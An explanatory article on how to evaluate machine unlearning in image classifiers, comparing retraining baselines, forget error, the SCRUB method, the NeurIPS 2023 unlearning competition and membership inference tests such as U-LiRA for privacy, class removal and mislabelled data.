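# How to test machine unlearning when the purpose is privacy, class removal or bias removal

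## What machine unlearning is and how its results are scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026), most of the early work responded to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Erasing a stored file is easy, but training has already spread the file's effect over the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) points out that someone who can only query the model can often recover information about the deleted data.

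Suppose a second-hand marketplace runs an image classifier, a program that assigns each uploaded photo to one of ten categories. The company trained it on 50,000 photos, 5,000 per category. Three requests come in. A seller closes her account and withdraws her 200 photos, all of bicycles. The company stops listing child car seats and wants the classifier to drop that category. The data team finds that 300 photos labelled "bicycle" show scooters, which have their own category.

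The *original model* is the classifier before unlearning. The *forget set* is the photos whose influence must be removed, such as the seller's 200 bicycle photos, all 5,000 car seat photos, or the 300 mislabelled scooter photos. The *retain set* is the rest of the training photos, so for the seller's request it holds 49,800. An unlearning method modifies the original model to produce the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is what the company would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

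### Retraining as the reference

Evaluations usually compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, which shows how the model would behave if it had never trained on the forget set. The retrained model will probably still label most of the seller's bicycles correctly, because it learned from thousands of other bicycles that remain in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a successful unlearned model should then label them correctly too. Under the classic definition, unlearning removes only what the model gained from training on the seller's photos.

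Retraining may be the right choice for the company if its model is a ten-category photo sorter. It is harder to justify when the model is larger, because one training run costs a great deal, or when requests are frequent, because each one requires another run.

*Exact unlearning* produces the same distribution of models as retraining would. The best-known method that takes less computation than full retraining is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues described in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the data into shards, trains one small model per shard with no exchange between them, and combines their answers for each new photo. Within a shard, the developer trains the model slice by slice and saves a copy of the parameters at each stage. To remove a photo, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

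With 20 shards, removing one photo takes roughly a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, or less if retraining can start from a saved copy. But if the seller's 200 photos are scattered at random over those 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 29,000, so practically every shard needs retraining. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the worst case and adds that such combined models can be less accurate than other designs. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on how language-model researchers use the word "unlearning", says that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models.

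*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the original model's parameters to bring them close to those that retraining would have produced. Fine-tuning trains the model a little longer on the retain set only. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, raising the model's loss (a numerical measure of its error) instead of lowering it. Both are heuristics, with no proof of how close they get to retraining. *Certified* methods have such a proof, but most of the proofs assume convex loss functions, which deep neural networks do not have. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods with guarantees for the non-convex case.

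### The epsilon-delta definition

Unlearning is "close to retraining" when the probability distribution of models it might produce is close to the distribution of models that retraining might produce. The definition can't require identical parameters because training involves chance, in the starting values and in the order of the examples, so even two retraining runs on the same data end with slightly different models.

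Write D for the full training data, F for the forget set and D∖F for the retain set. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model and A(D∖F) the retrained one. Let U be the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the data and the forget set. Then U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set T of possible models, both of these hold:

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

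Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] + δ

Pr stands for probability and ∈ for "belongs to". The set T can be any property of a model, such as giving this particular bicycle photo more than 99% confidence. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes epsilon (ε) as a multiplicative margin and delta (δ) as an additive one. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. The form comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's data.

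Suppose retraining produces a model with the 99% property in 20% of runs, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first inequality limits the unlearned model's chance of having the property to at most 23.1%, and the second requires it to be at least 17.2%, so both bounds are close to the retraining rate. At ε = 50, the multiplier e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, and the definition rules out almost nothing.

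Epsilon also limits how well a tester can tell whether a given model came from unlearning or from retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues adapt a result from differential privacy, under which the tester's false positive rate plus e^ε times the false negative rate must be at least 1 − δ, and the same holds with the two rates swapped. If δ is zero and the two rates are equal, the tester's error rate cannot fall below 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is 50% at ε = 0 (pure guessing), 47.5% at ε = 0.1, and about 5% at ε = 3.

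*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that most researchers test the definition empirically instead of proving a value of ε for their method. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that repeatedly trains and unlearns, then uses the finished model to guess which batches of data were in the forget set. More accurate guesses raise the lower bound on ε. The bounds stayed very small for two certified methods, consistent with their guarantees, but frequently exceeded 50 to 60 for heuristics, including fine-tuning and gradient ascent. The audit sets δ to zero and gives the tester the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data, which is more information than most outsiders would have. Even so, bounds this large seriously weaken any claim that these heuristics match retraining under this definition.

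The retrained model is an imperfect reference. It depends on one training recipe, and *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cautions that other valid models trained on the retain set may exist. The retain set may also contain information correlated with the forget set, such as another seller's photo of the same bicycle. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical result by Thudi and colleagues that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar parameters, so matching the retrained model's parameters would be weaker evidence of unlearning than it seems.

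A related reason U takes the data D as an input is that the model and the forget set alone may not determine the result of retraining. For example, a toy model might store only the largest number in its training data. The datasets {3, 9} and {7, 9} both give the model 9, but if the 9 is removed, retraining gives 3 for the first dataset and 7 for the second. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that several standard learning algorithms have this problem, and derive limits on how closely any method can match retraining when it receives only the model and the forget set.

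### Forget, retain and test error

Comparing whole distributions takes many training runs, so most papers also report something much simpler, the share of examples that the model gets wrong. For any set X of labelled examples:

Err(X) = 1 − (examples in X whose predicted label equals their recorded label) / (all examples in X)

*Forget error* is this quantity measured on the forget set, *retain error* is measured on the retain set, and *test error* is measured on held-out examples that no model trained on. The recorded label is the one the example had in training, even if it was wrong, so answering "scooter" for any of the 300 mislabelled scooters counts as an error.

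Here is how the seller's request might turn out, with 1,000 test photos and invented figures:

| Model | Forget error | Retain error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 200 (0%) | 498 of 49,800 (1%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Retrained | 18 of 200 (9%) | 498 of 49,800 (1%) | 81 of 1,000 (8.1%) |
| Unlearned | 60 of 200 (30%) | 996 of 49,800 (2%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

The original model classifies all her photos correctly because it trained on them. The retrained model misclassifies 9% of them, as it would with any other unfamiliar bicycle photos. The unlearned model misclassifies 30%, which is 21 percentage points above the retrained model, and it is also slightly worse at everything else. Many papers report accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the error. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), for example, mainly measures unlearning by the absolute gap between the unlearned and retrained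 models' accuracy on the forget set.

### Kinds of forget set

The same forget error can be normal for one request and unusual for another, depending on what remains in the retain set. *Selective removal* removes some examples of a class and leaves others, as with the seller's bicycles. Removing the mislabelled scooters is also selective if they are classified by their recorded label. *Class removal* removes every training example of a class, as with the car seats. In the *removal of random examples*, the experimenter draws the forget set at random from the whole training set, so every class normally loses a few examples and keeps most.

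In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) removed a random 10% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and retrained a network on the rest. The network still labelled 97.42% of the removed truck images as trucks. When they instead removed every truck image from the training data, the retrained network labelled 69.32% of the removed images as automobiles, 13.47% as airplanes, 12.60% as ships and none as trucks.

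Kurmanji and colleagues found the same split between selective and class removal. On CIFAR-10, their retrained network had a forget error of 100% after removing a whole class, but about 30% after removing 100 images from that class. On a set of celebrity faces, with one class per person, the retrained network's forget error after selective removal was only 1%, because it could still learn to recognize each person from their remaining photos. A forget error of 30% would therefore match retraining in the selective CIFAR-10 experiment but be far too high in the faces experiment, so the number is hard to interpret without a retrained model from the same experiment for comparison.

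Class removal also complicates the test set, because some test images belong to the removed class. *Erase at the Core* (2026) therefore splits the test images into those from the removed classes and those from the remaining ones.

Random forget sets are convenient and common in experiments, but real deletion requests won't be random. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue that requests will depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles, and on the data itself. A good score on random removals is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle related requests, such as those from a guild of authors who all withdraw their books together.

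### Membership inference, and what every evaluation weighs

A *membership inference attack* is a test that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. It can work because models tend to be more confident, and more often right, on examples they trained on. In unlearning, the attack tries to distinguish forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. With equal numbers of each, random guessing is 50% accurate, and the attack should score about the same on a retrained model if the two groups are otherwise alike. A score near 50% does not by itself prove success, as *Learning with Unlearning* acknowledges, because a weak attack will score about 50% on almost any model.

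Every evaluation has to weigh how well the model has forgotten, how useful it remains, and how much computation the unlearning took. The problem becomes trivial if any one of these is left out. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that retraining from scratch solves it if computation is unlimited, and that a model that ignores the data altogether solves it if the model doesn't have to be useful.

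Efficiency is usually measured by running time, and approximate methods are not always faster than retraining. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image network, Kurmanji and colleagues found that their own method, SCRUB, was seven to eight times faster than retraining. An older method, Fisher forgetting, took more than ten times as long as retraining.

A 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS combined the three in one score. Its 1,121 teams had to remove certain people's face photos from a model that predicts age. Triantafillou and colleagues, who report the results, excluded any method that needed more than roughly 20% of the retraining time. They then multiplied each remaining method's forgetting score by two ratios, the unlearned model's retain accuracy divided by the retrained model's, and the same ratio for test accuracy. For the invented marketplace figures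 above, the ratios are 98/99 and 91/91.9, so the lost usefulness would lower the unlearned model's forgetting score by about 2%.

The two accuracies and the running time are standard measurements, but forgetting is harder to score. The organisers had to design their own score for it. Cianfarani and Cohen find little standardisation across the field, and Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the definition of forgetting depends on the application.

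## Does forgetting mean the same thing for every purpose?

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that what forgetting means depends on why the data is being removed, and say they are the first to make this argument. The seller who closes her account wants privacy, while the data team that finds mislabelled scooters has nobody's privacy to protect and wants a classifier that works better. Different purposes also justify different sacrifices. To protect the seller's privacy, the company might accept a slightly less accurate classifier, as long as outsiders can't tell that it was once trained on her photos. When the company removes old photos to keep the classifier current, accuracy is the goal, and leftover traces of those photos may do no harm.

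Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the forget error that counts as success depends on the purpose of unlearning. To remove a bias, a company puts the examples that taught the model that bias into the forget set. Their labels represent unwanted behaviour, so the model should never predict them, and forget error should be as high as possible. For privacy, forget error should be only as high as the retrained model's. If the model does unusually badly on a photo, people may be able to tell that someone had it removed, a problem known as *over-forgetting*. They treat confusion between classes separately. In that case, wrong labels have taught the model to mix up two classes, and unlearning succeeds when the model stops confusing them.

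Their last premise is that retraining is too unreliable a standard to override these differences. Besides the result by Thudi and colleagues, they cite Goel and colleagues, who argue that a method can score worse merely because it doesn't match one particular retrained model. They conclude that each purpose needs its own measure of forgetting.

Most of this is hard to dispute, but even if nobody wants the label, it doesn't clearly follow that more error on the forget set is always better. The model must not answer with that label, but this leaves open what it should answer instead.

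### SCRUB and its rewinding step

Kurmanji and colleagues designed their method, SCRUB (SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound), to first reach a high forget error and then reduce it if the purpose is privacy. SCRUB uses two copies of the original model. The *teacher* stays fixed, and training turns the *student* into the unlearned model.

SCRUB needs a measure of how far the student's answer for an image x has moved from the teacher's. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

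d(x) = Σ p(k) · ln( p(k) / q(k) ), summed over the classes k

Here p(k) is the probability that the teacher gives to class k, and q(k) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a photo 90% for "bicycle" and 10% for "scooter". If the student gives the same probabilities, d is 0. If the student gives 50% to each, d is 0.37, and if it swaps the teacher's two probabilities, d is 1.76.

Training then looks for the student that minimises

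(α/N_r) · Σ d(x) over the retain set + (γ/N_r) · Σ ℓ(x, y) over the retain set − (1/N_f) · Σ d(x) over the forget set

N_r and N_f are the numbers of retained and forgotten photos, and the developer chooses the weights α and γ. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on retained photos. The second is the ordinary training loss ℓ, which penalises the student when it fails to predict a retained photo's recorded label y. The third has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression pushes the student away from the teacher on forgotten photos.

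The third term has no natural stopping point. If the teacher is sure that a photo shows a bicycle, d keeps growing as the student's probability for "bicycle" shrinks towards zero. The expression also doesn't include the retrained model. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, note that the basic procedure maximises forget error, whereas unlearning more typically tries to match the model's error on unseen data. They say the difficult question for privacy is when to stop.

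The terms conflict, and Kurmanji and colleagues found that optimising them together made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set, which moves the student away from the teacher, and a pass over the retain set, which restores its performance, then finishes with a few extra retain-set passes. When they left out the retain-set passes, the student forgot but also got worse on everything else. With too few forget-set passes, the error on the forget set fell back again.

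For privacy, SCRUB adds a step called *rewinding*. The developer saves a copy of the student after every pass and sets aside images that resemble the forget set. For the seller's request, these would be bicycle photos that the classifier never trained on. At the end of SCRUB, the developer measures the final student's error on these held-out photos and goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to it. If the saved copies misclassify 2%, 7%, 10%, 19% and 30% of the seller's photos, and the last one misclassifies 9% of the held-out photos, the developer picks the copy with 10%.

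This avoids retraining a model just to measure its forget error. The idea is that the final student has forgotten as much as it ever will, so its remaining accuracy on unseen bicycles comes from the retain set. But if pushing the student away from the seller's bicycles has also made it worse at recognising other bicycles, the target error will be too high. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that SCRUB can also fail by stopping before forget error reaches the right level, in which case no saved copy is good enough.

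### Removing 100 images from a class

Selective removal on CIFAR-10 shows the clearest conflict between the criteria. Kurmanji and colleagues trained a ResNet on 40,000 images and removed 100 dog images (class 5), which left about 3,900 dog images in the retain set. They ran each experiment three times.

In the reported runs for bias removal, average forget error was 0% for the original model, 29.67% for the retrained model and 70.33% for SCRUB. SCRUB did best by a wide margin under the maximal-error criterion. NegGrad+, which fine-tunes on the retain set while reversing the gradient for the forget set, came second at 53.7%. It also raised test error to 22.7%, compared with 18.04% for SCRUB.

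For privacy, they trained a simple membership inference attack. It takes the model's loss on an image and guesses whether the image was a forgotten dog or a dog from the test set. (U-LiRA, which builds a separate decision rule for each example, is a much stronger attack.) The privacy experiments were a separate set of runs, but the appendix gives forget error for those as well, so both criteria can be applied to the same models:

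| Model (ResNet, 100 dogs removed) | Forget error | Attack accuracy | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 65.33% | 17.41% |
| Retrained | 29.33% | 54.00% | 17.38% |
| SCRUB | 71.67% | 78.00% | 17.01% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.33% | 58.67% | 17.54% |

SCRUB, which did best on bias removal, left the removed images easier to spot than they were before any unlearning. Test error doesn't reveal this problem, since SCRUB's is the lowest of the four methods.

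Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Imagine a cruder attacker who sees only whether the model labels an image correctly. Let f be the forget error and u the model's error on unseen images of the same class. With equal numbers of forgotten and unseen images, this attacker's best rule is right in

50% + |f − u| / 2

of cases. The retrained model never saw the 100 dogs, so its forget error of about 29% is a fair estimate of u. For the original model, f is 0 and the formula gives 64.7%, very close to the measured 65.33%. For SCRUB it gives 71.2%. The real attack reached 78%, presumably because it also uses the size of the loss. The estimate assumes that u is about the same in every model, which may not be true after SCRUB.

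Privacy therefore depends on how far the forget error is from u in either direction. The original model's forget error is 29 points below u, and SCRUB's is 42 points above it. If a model satisfied the bias criterion perfectly, with a forget error of 100%, even the crude attacker would be about 85% accurate.

Rewinding brought attack accuracy down to 58.67%, most of the way to the retrained model's 54%, but the correction was imprecise. The rewound model's forget error averaged ten points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 14.64 points over the three runs, so the procedure must have stopped at very different points in different runs.

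The conflict was much weaker in All-CNN, a smaller convolutional network. The figures here come from the appendix, because the main text's table seems to have its two All-CNN columns swapped. For the same kind of removal, the retrained All-CNN had a forget error of 26.67% and an attack accuracy of 51.33%. SCRUB had a forget error of 33.00% and an attack accuracy of 51.00%, compared with the original model's attack accuracy of 68.67%. So SCRUB did well on privacy even without rewinding, but only because its forget error was far below the maximum, which is a poor result by the bias criterion.

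Over-forgetting also occurs with methods other than SCRUB and on architectures other than ResNet. On All-CNN, NegGrad+ had a forget error of 47.00%, about 20 points above the retrained model, and an attack accuracy of 73.00%, again worse than no unlearning. Attack accuracy was even higher, at 77.67%, for Bad-T, a method that trains the student to imitate a deliberately incompetent teacher on the forget set. Bad-T's forget error was only 1.67%, meaning its models almost always gave the removed images their recorded label, yet the attack could still identify those images from their losses. A forget error close to the retrained model's would therefore be weak evidence of privacy by itself.

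It is less certain how often SCRUB overshoots this badly. Kurmanji and colleagues also removed ten images of one class from a far larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. SCRUB's forget error was 45%, against 19% for retraining, but its attack accuracy was 56%, slightly below the original model's 58%. With ten forgotten images, the measurement is extremely noisy (SCRUB's standard deviation was almost 20 points), so this neither confirms nor refutes the ResNet result. On the celebrity faces, where SCRUB's forget error stayed at 6% or less after selective removal, its attack accuracy never exceeded the original model's.

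### Removing the whole class

When Kurmanji and colleagues removed every dog image instead of 100 of them, the conflict disappeared. The retrained model and SCRUB both had a forget error of 100% on both networks. With ResNet, attack accuracy was 49.33% for the retrained model, 52.20% for SCRUB and 71.10% for the original; with All-CNN, it was 48.73%, 54.30% and 71.40%. Rewinding changed nothing because SCRUB had not raised forget error above the retrained model's.

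Whether the criteria conflict depends on what a model can still learn from the retained data. The target forget error is 100% for bias removal and r, the forget error of the retrained model, for privacy, so the gap between the targets is 100% − r. When 100 dog images are removed, the model can still learn what a dog looks like from the other 3,900, so r is about 29% and the targets are about 71 points apart. For the faces, r was between 0.3% and 1.7%, so the targets are more than 98 points apart, although no method in the study produced results far enough from retraining to show this gap. When all the dog images are removed, the retain set has no examples labeled "dog", so the retrained model never predicts that label, r is 100%, and the two targets are the same.

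The size of the forget set matters for the same reason. Kurmanji and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with 100, 150, 175 and 200 removed images and found rewinding most useful for the smaller sets. When the company removes fewer images of a class, the model has more left to learn that class from, so it is easier to overshoot.

The criteria coincide only on forget error. Two models can both never predict "dog" and still differ in how confident they are in their wrong answers, which may be why SCRUB's attack accuracy stays a few points above the retrained model's. They can also differ in their accuracy on the remaining classes. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a classifier. The retrained model labelled none of the removed images correctly and SCRUB only 1.1%, but on test images from the remaining classes SCRUB's accuracy was 65.7%, against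 75.6% for the retrained model. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the removed images to 1.5%, but its accuracy on the remaining classes was only 11.3%.

### One definition, whatever the motive

The opposing view is that unlearning always means matching the retrained model, whatever the reason for the request. This is still the usual starting point. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that retraining is widely regarded as the gold standard, although it lists correcting erroneous data and removing classes as uses outside privacy. Radić and colleagues also define unlearning by closeness to retraining, and they ask how much a learning algorithm must memorise about its training data to handle arbitrary deletion requests later.

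Yoon and colleagues make the most thorough case for it. They write about language models, but their argument applies generally. A forget set is a definite list of examples, and training without it gives a definite model to compare against. A request to remove bias provides neither, so somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as biased and how far the correction should reach. Two careful people could decide differently, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

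Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning should not suppress an ability the retrained model has, and that any sign in the unlearned model of an ability the retrained model lacks shows remaining influence. The retrained ResNet recognised about 71% of the 100 removed dogs without having seen them. The original recognised all of them, so training on those images had contributed about 29 points. SCRUB lowered recognition by 72 points. The extra 42 points came from knowledge the model should have kept, because it had learned it from the other 3,900 dogs. On this view SCRUB failed, even if the task is called "bias removal".

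The definition also covers harmful data, since a model retrained without poisoned examples should not show the behaviour that the poison caused. If a withdrawn dataset made the model better at some general skill, the unlearned model should lose that improvement, even if the developer would rather keep it.

Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model may not be what anyone wants to deploy. It may, for instance, still give an answer that the company hoped to get rid of, because the same information survives elsewhere in the retain set. They agree that this can happen, but reply that the company then has a different goal, which should have its own name and baseline. They also consider the objection that retraining a large model is too expensive, and answer that cost doesn't change what "unlearning" means. They say a developer who can't retrain should use the best available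 substitute, such as a copy saved before the forget set entered training, and state what it stands in for. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that researchers add qualifiers to make clear which guarantee they are claiming.

### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

The 2023 NeurIPS competition applied the single definition. Its organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, estimated the ε of the epsilon-delta definition separately for every forgotten face photo. They ran each entry 512 times, each time from the same original model, and compared the 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones.

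For a given photo, each model assigns some probability to the correct age group. The organisers rescaled these probabilities, which gave them 512 numbers from unlearned models and 512 from retrained models. They then looked for the rule that best separated the two groups. Some rules used one threshold and some used two, because one group was sometimes bunched tightly in the middle of the other, where a single threshold separates them badly. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that a rule takes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. The limits on a tester's error rates given earlier, solved for ε, yield the estimate

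ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

with δ fixed at a small value. The organisers kept the highest ε that any rule achieved, since failing to separate the groups with a bad rule proves little. With δ at zero, a rule that errs 30% of the time in both directions gives an ε of 0.85. One that errs 5% of the time gives 2.94.

They converted each ε into points, halving the points for every further step of 0.5, and averaged the points over the forgotten photos. The photo with an ε of 2.94 would earn a sixteenth of the points of the photo with 0.85. They then multiplied this average, the forgetting score, by the two accuracy ratios.

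After the competition, the organisers retested seven top entries alongside five existing methods, using 1,024 models of each kind and many repetitions. Several entries beat all five methods. Most entries had an erasing phase followed by a repair phase. The one with the best forgetting score reset the 99% of weights with the smallest values in the network's main layers, then fine-tuned the resulting network on the retain set. The accuracy ratios also reduced its score the most. SCRUB, by contrast, had high retain and test accuracy but a low forgetting score. The organisers chose SCRUB's settings to maximise the competition's score, so tuning for the wrong target can't explain its low forgetting score. However, they searched only a small grid of settings and report no result for the rewound version.

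They also checked the most common shortcut, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. It was a poor substitute, because several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. Suppose, for example, that retrained models reliably get photo A right and photo B wrong, and unlearned models do the reverse. The accuracy gap is zero, yet either photo is enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

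The competition shows that researchers can measure closeness to retraining fairly directly, but that doing so takes a great deal of computation. A company that retrains hundreds of models to check one deletion has no use for approximate unlearning. The organisers make the same point, and suggest that evaluation is worthwhile only if a method's performance carries over to new forget sets and datasets. When they applied the methods to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the top entries still beat the existing methods.

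The competition is weaker evidence for a single definition. Its scenario was people asking for their photos to be deleted, and Kurmanji and colleagues also use the retrained model as the reference for that purpose. The organisers write that their definition may not suit every application, and that the older methods may have been built for purposes where other measures are preferable.

### Testing each view against the other

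So the two sides agree about privacy but disagree about faulty data. The experiment with the 100 dogs is weaker evidence on faulty data than it looks. Kurmanji and colleagues reported it as bias removal, but the images were ordinary dogs with correct labels, so there was no bias to remove. A model that stops classifying them as dogs has become worse, which makes "maximal forget error" look more different from retraining than it would in a realistic case.

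When labels are wrong, retraining already produces a very high forget error. In their confusion experiments, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped labels between two classes and put all the mislabelled images in the forget set. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the retrained model's forget error was between 90% and 100%. Triantafillou and colleagues explain why in their 2026 paper on untraining. If someone labels a cat as a chair, a model can learn that label only by memorising the example, so a model trained without it would have no basis for predicting "chair".

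The same is true of the marketplace. A classifier retrained without the 300 scooters labelled "bicycle" will call most of them scooters, so its forget error will be near 100%. The maximal-error criterion requires hardly anything more. Where it does require much more than retraining, as with the dogs, the recorded labels are mostly right and the extra errors are damage. Maximal forget error is therefore of little use as a separate goal. It doesn't even show that the fault is gone, because a classifier that called all 300 scooters car seats would fully meet the criterion.

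The single definition has trouble when only some of the bad data has been found. Suppose 900 scooters are mislabelled as bicycles and the data team has found only 300. The other 600 stay in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set would learn the mistake again. An unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly would preserve the fault that the company wanted to remove. This situation is likely to be common, since people who clean data rarely find every bad example. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which methods designed to match retraining failed badly when researchers had identified only part of the corrupted data.

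Matching the model retrained without these 300 photos is the wrong measure of success for the data team, whatever the task is called. Yoon and colleagues could consistently reply that correcting the whole fault is a different task and needs a different name, but that doesn't help the team much, because they still need to know how to judge success.

The 2026 paper by Triantafillou and colleagues takes a position between these two. (Eleni Triantafillou, its first author, also led the competition report and co-wrote the SCRUB paper.) Triantafillou and colleagues always use a retrained model as the reference, but the data it must not have seen depends on the purpose. For *untraining*, the reference omits only the forget set. For *unlearning*, a word they would reserve for this second case, it omits every training example of the unwanted concept or behaviour, including those that nobody listed.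 The seller's request is untraining, so the reference trains on everything except her 200 photos. The scooter problem is unlearning in this sense, so its reference omits all 900 mislabelled photos, although the team can identify only 300. If the forget set already contains every example, as with the car seats, the two references are the same model.

This position accounts for the experiments better than the other two. It explains why the criteria coincided when Kurmanji and colleagues removed a whole class. It also keeps their correct point that the purpose changes the target, without treating errors as a goal in themselves. The choice of test changes too. A membership inference attack on the 300 known scooters might fail completely, which would be evidence that untraining had worked, even if the classifier still labelled other scooters as bicycles. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore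 consider such an attack on the forget set the wrong test for removing a behaviour.

The paper that makes this proposal acknowledges a practical weakness. To train the reference for the scooter problem, the company would have to know which 600 other photos to leave out, and if it knew that, it could add them to the forget set. Researchers can build the reference when they have planted the wrong labels themselves, but the company has to test the behaviour directly, for instance by checking whether the classifier now recognises scooters in new photos with verified labels. For some abilities, the reference doesn't exist even in principle. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a network can learn from almost any image, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out.

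## Privacy removal: forgotten data should look like unseen data

Both sides in the debate over definitions agree that after the seller closes her account, her photos should leave no more trace in the classifier than photos it never trained on. To test this, the company needs a more exact definition. A forgotten photo is *indistinguishable from unseen data* if an observer who has the photo and the unlearned model can't tell, better than by guessing, whether the model trained on the photo and then forgot it or never trained on it. Revealing that a bicycle photo was in the training data may do little harm, but if a clinic trained the model on its patients' scans, knowing that someone's scan was in the training data reveals that they were a patient.

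An unlearned model should treat a forgotten photo as if it had never seen it, which can still mean labelling it correctly. Suppose we retrain 100 models without the forget set, and 95 of them correctly label an ordinary photo of a dog from that set. If the unlearned model labels it "frog", the mistake is suspicious. Suppose another photo in the set shows a dog half hidden under a blanket, and only 30 of the retrained models recognise it. If the unlearned model confidently labels this one "dog", that is suspicious too, because it suggests that the model still retains information about the photo.

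So the right result differs from photo to photo, and a method can forget too little or too much. A model that forgets too much can still label the photo correctly. If models that never saw the ordinary dog are usually 95% confident in "dog", a confidence of only 80% may reveal that the model has forgotten the photo.

### The membership game and the basic attack

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) states the criterion as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger trains a model, picks a forget set and runs the unlearning method. The challenger then flips a fair coin to choose between a photo from the forget set and a photo from the same source that the model never trained on. The adversary receives the photo and the unlearned model, and guesses which group the photo came from. If the adversary is right only half the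 time over many rounds, the attack has failed to distinguish forgotten photos from unseen ones.

The adversary in this game knows where the data comes from and how the training and unlearning procedures work, and can run both on other data. Few real outsiders know this much. Hayes and colleagues assume it because papers on unlearning rarely specify which attackers their methods should defend against, and a privacy claim that holds only against weak attackers has little value.

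The basic attack, which Kurmanji and colleagues used on the 100 dogs, applies the same rule to every photo. The tester records the unlearned model's loss on each forgotten photo and on an equal number of unseen ones. The tester then trains a simple classifier on half of each group to separate forgotten from unseen photos by their loss, and measures its accuracy on the other half.

One rule for all photos can miss errors that cancel out, as the accuracy gap in the NeurIPS competition can. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on an easy photo to what is normal for a hard one, and leaves the loss on a hard photo as low as is normal for an easy one. The forgotten and unseen photos then have the same mix of losses, and the rule does no better than chance. An attacker who knows the normal loss for each photo would be right every time.

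### U-LiRA, step by step

U-LiRA works out what is normal for each photo. Hayes and colleagues adapted it from LiRA, the "likelihood ratio attack" on ordinary models by Carlini and colleagues. To attack one photo, the tester does the following:

1. Train many models on datasets that include the photo, then make each of them unlearn it.
2. Train many more models without the photo. Researchers call these practice models, and the ones from step 1, *shadow models*.
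3. Record the probability p that each shadow model gives to the photo's recorded label, and convert it to the score s = ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a bell curve to the scores from the "forgotten" models and another to the scores from the "unseen" models.
5. Calculate the same score for the model under attack and check which curve makes it more likely.

The conversion in step 3 spreads out probabilities that crowd together near 100%. A model that is 99% confident has a score of 4.6, and one that is 99.9% confident has a score of 6.9.

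Write N(s; μ, σ²) for the height at s of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With equal chances of "forgotten" and "unseen" at the start, the attack's estimate is

Pr(forgotten) = N(s; μ_f, σ_f²) / [ N(s; μ_f, σ_f²) + N(s; μ_u, σ_u²) ]

where f marks the curve for forgotten and u the curve for unseen. Suppose that, for our ordinary dog, the scores average 1 in models that forgot it and 3 in models that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model under attack gives "dog" a probability of 80%, so its score is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The "forgotten" curve has a height of 0.370 there and the "unseen" curve 0.108. The likelihood ratio is 3.4, and the estimated probability that the model forgot this photo is 77%. If the model had been 95% confident, the same calculation would give 13%. In both cases the model labels the dog correctly.

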